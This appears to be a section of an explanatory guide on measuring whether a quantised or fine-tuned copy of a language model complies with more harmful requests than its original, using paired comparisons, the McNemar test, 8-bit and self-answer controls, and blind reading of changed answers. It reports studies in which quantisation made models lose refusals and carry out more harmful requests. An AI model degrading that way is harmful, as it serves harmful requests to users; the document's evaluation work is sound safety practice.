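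### Comparing a copy with its original

Someone who wants to check a copy can avoid many of these problems by running the same prompts on both versions and comparing the answers in pairs. Suppose the original carries out 40 of 400 harmful requests and the copy carries out 56:

| | Copy refuses | Copy complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 332 | 28 |
| **Original complies** | 12 | 28 |

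Forty labels changed, 28 towards compliance and 12 towards refusal. The net shift is

*(28 − 12) / 400 = 4 percentage points*

The 360 unchanged labels say nothing about the direction of the shift. If the copy were no more or less compliant than the original, each changed label would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 12:

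*p = 2 × P(12 or fewer heads in 40 tosses) ≈ 0.02*

The copy has therefore probably become more compliant, by roughly 1 to 7 percentage points (95 per cent interval). An unpaired test comparing 40 of 400 with 56 of 400 would give a *p* of about 0.08 and could miss the change.

Counting changed labels alone would be misleading, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the 40 had split 21 to 19, the shift would be half a point and *p* would be 0.87. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares copies of a 7B model on 67 tasks that required software tools. Between the 8-bit and 3-bit copies, 15 results changed, 7 for the worse and 8 for the better. Between the 8-bit and 2-bit copies, 22 changed, 21 of them for the worse. Only the 2-bit copy had clearly deteriorated, although the two counts are fairly close. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM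 Optimization* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding changed 18 per cent of Mistral 7B's decisions about whether to refuse, but only 9 per cent were lost refusals.

A small net change can also hide many individual changes. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested models that choose an answer from a fixed list. A 4-bit copy of one model answered only six fewer of 31,275 questions correctly than the original, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and almost as many from wrong to right. An operator who needs particular requests refused should look at the individual changes as well as the total.

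An 8-bit version made and run with the same software, as in Kaya's study, is a good control for a quantised copy, because some labels change even when quantisation does no real damage. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the common 8-bit GGUF format changed about 1 per cent of decisions, while restarting one server program changed up to 0.9 per cent. In Kadadekar's audit, that format shifted refusal rates by at most 2.6 points. If the 8-bit version in the example also shifts by about 4 points, the likely cause is the software or the chat template rather than 4-bit rounding.

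LLM.int8(), a common option for loading models at 8 bits, is not a good control. Abbas and colleagues found that it gives different answers depending on which prompts the software processes together. Regrouping the prompts changed 57 to 119 per cent as many answers as quantisation did.

One possible control for a fine-tuned copy is to train the starting model on the same questions but with its own answers. Fraser and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 1B in a later experiment, and harmful compliance ended up much lower than after training on the original datasets. If the control copy shifts as much as the real one, the new data probably aren't the cause.

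None of this corrects a judge that misreads the copy's style, so somebody should read the answers to prompts where the label changed, without knowing which version wrote them. In the example, that means reading 80 answers instead of 800. One reader in the Korean study marked 17 more answers unsafe in the fine-tuned copy than in the original. The 53 prompts where the guard's label had changed accounted for 16 of those, and the other 172 prompts for only one. A small sample of answers with unchanged labels should therefore be enough to check for harm that the judge missed in both versions.
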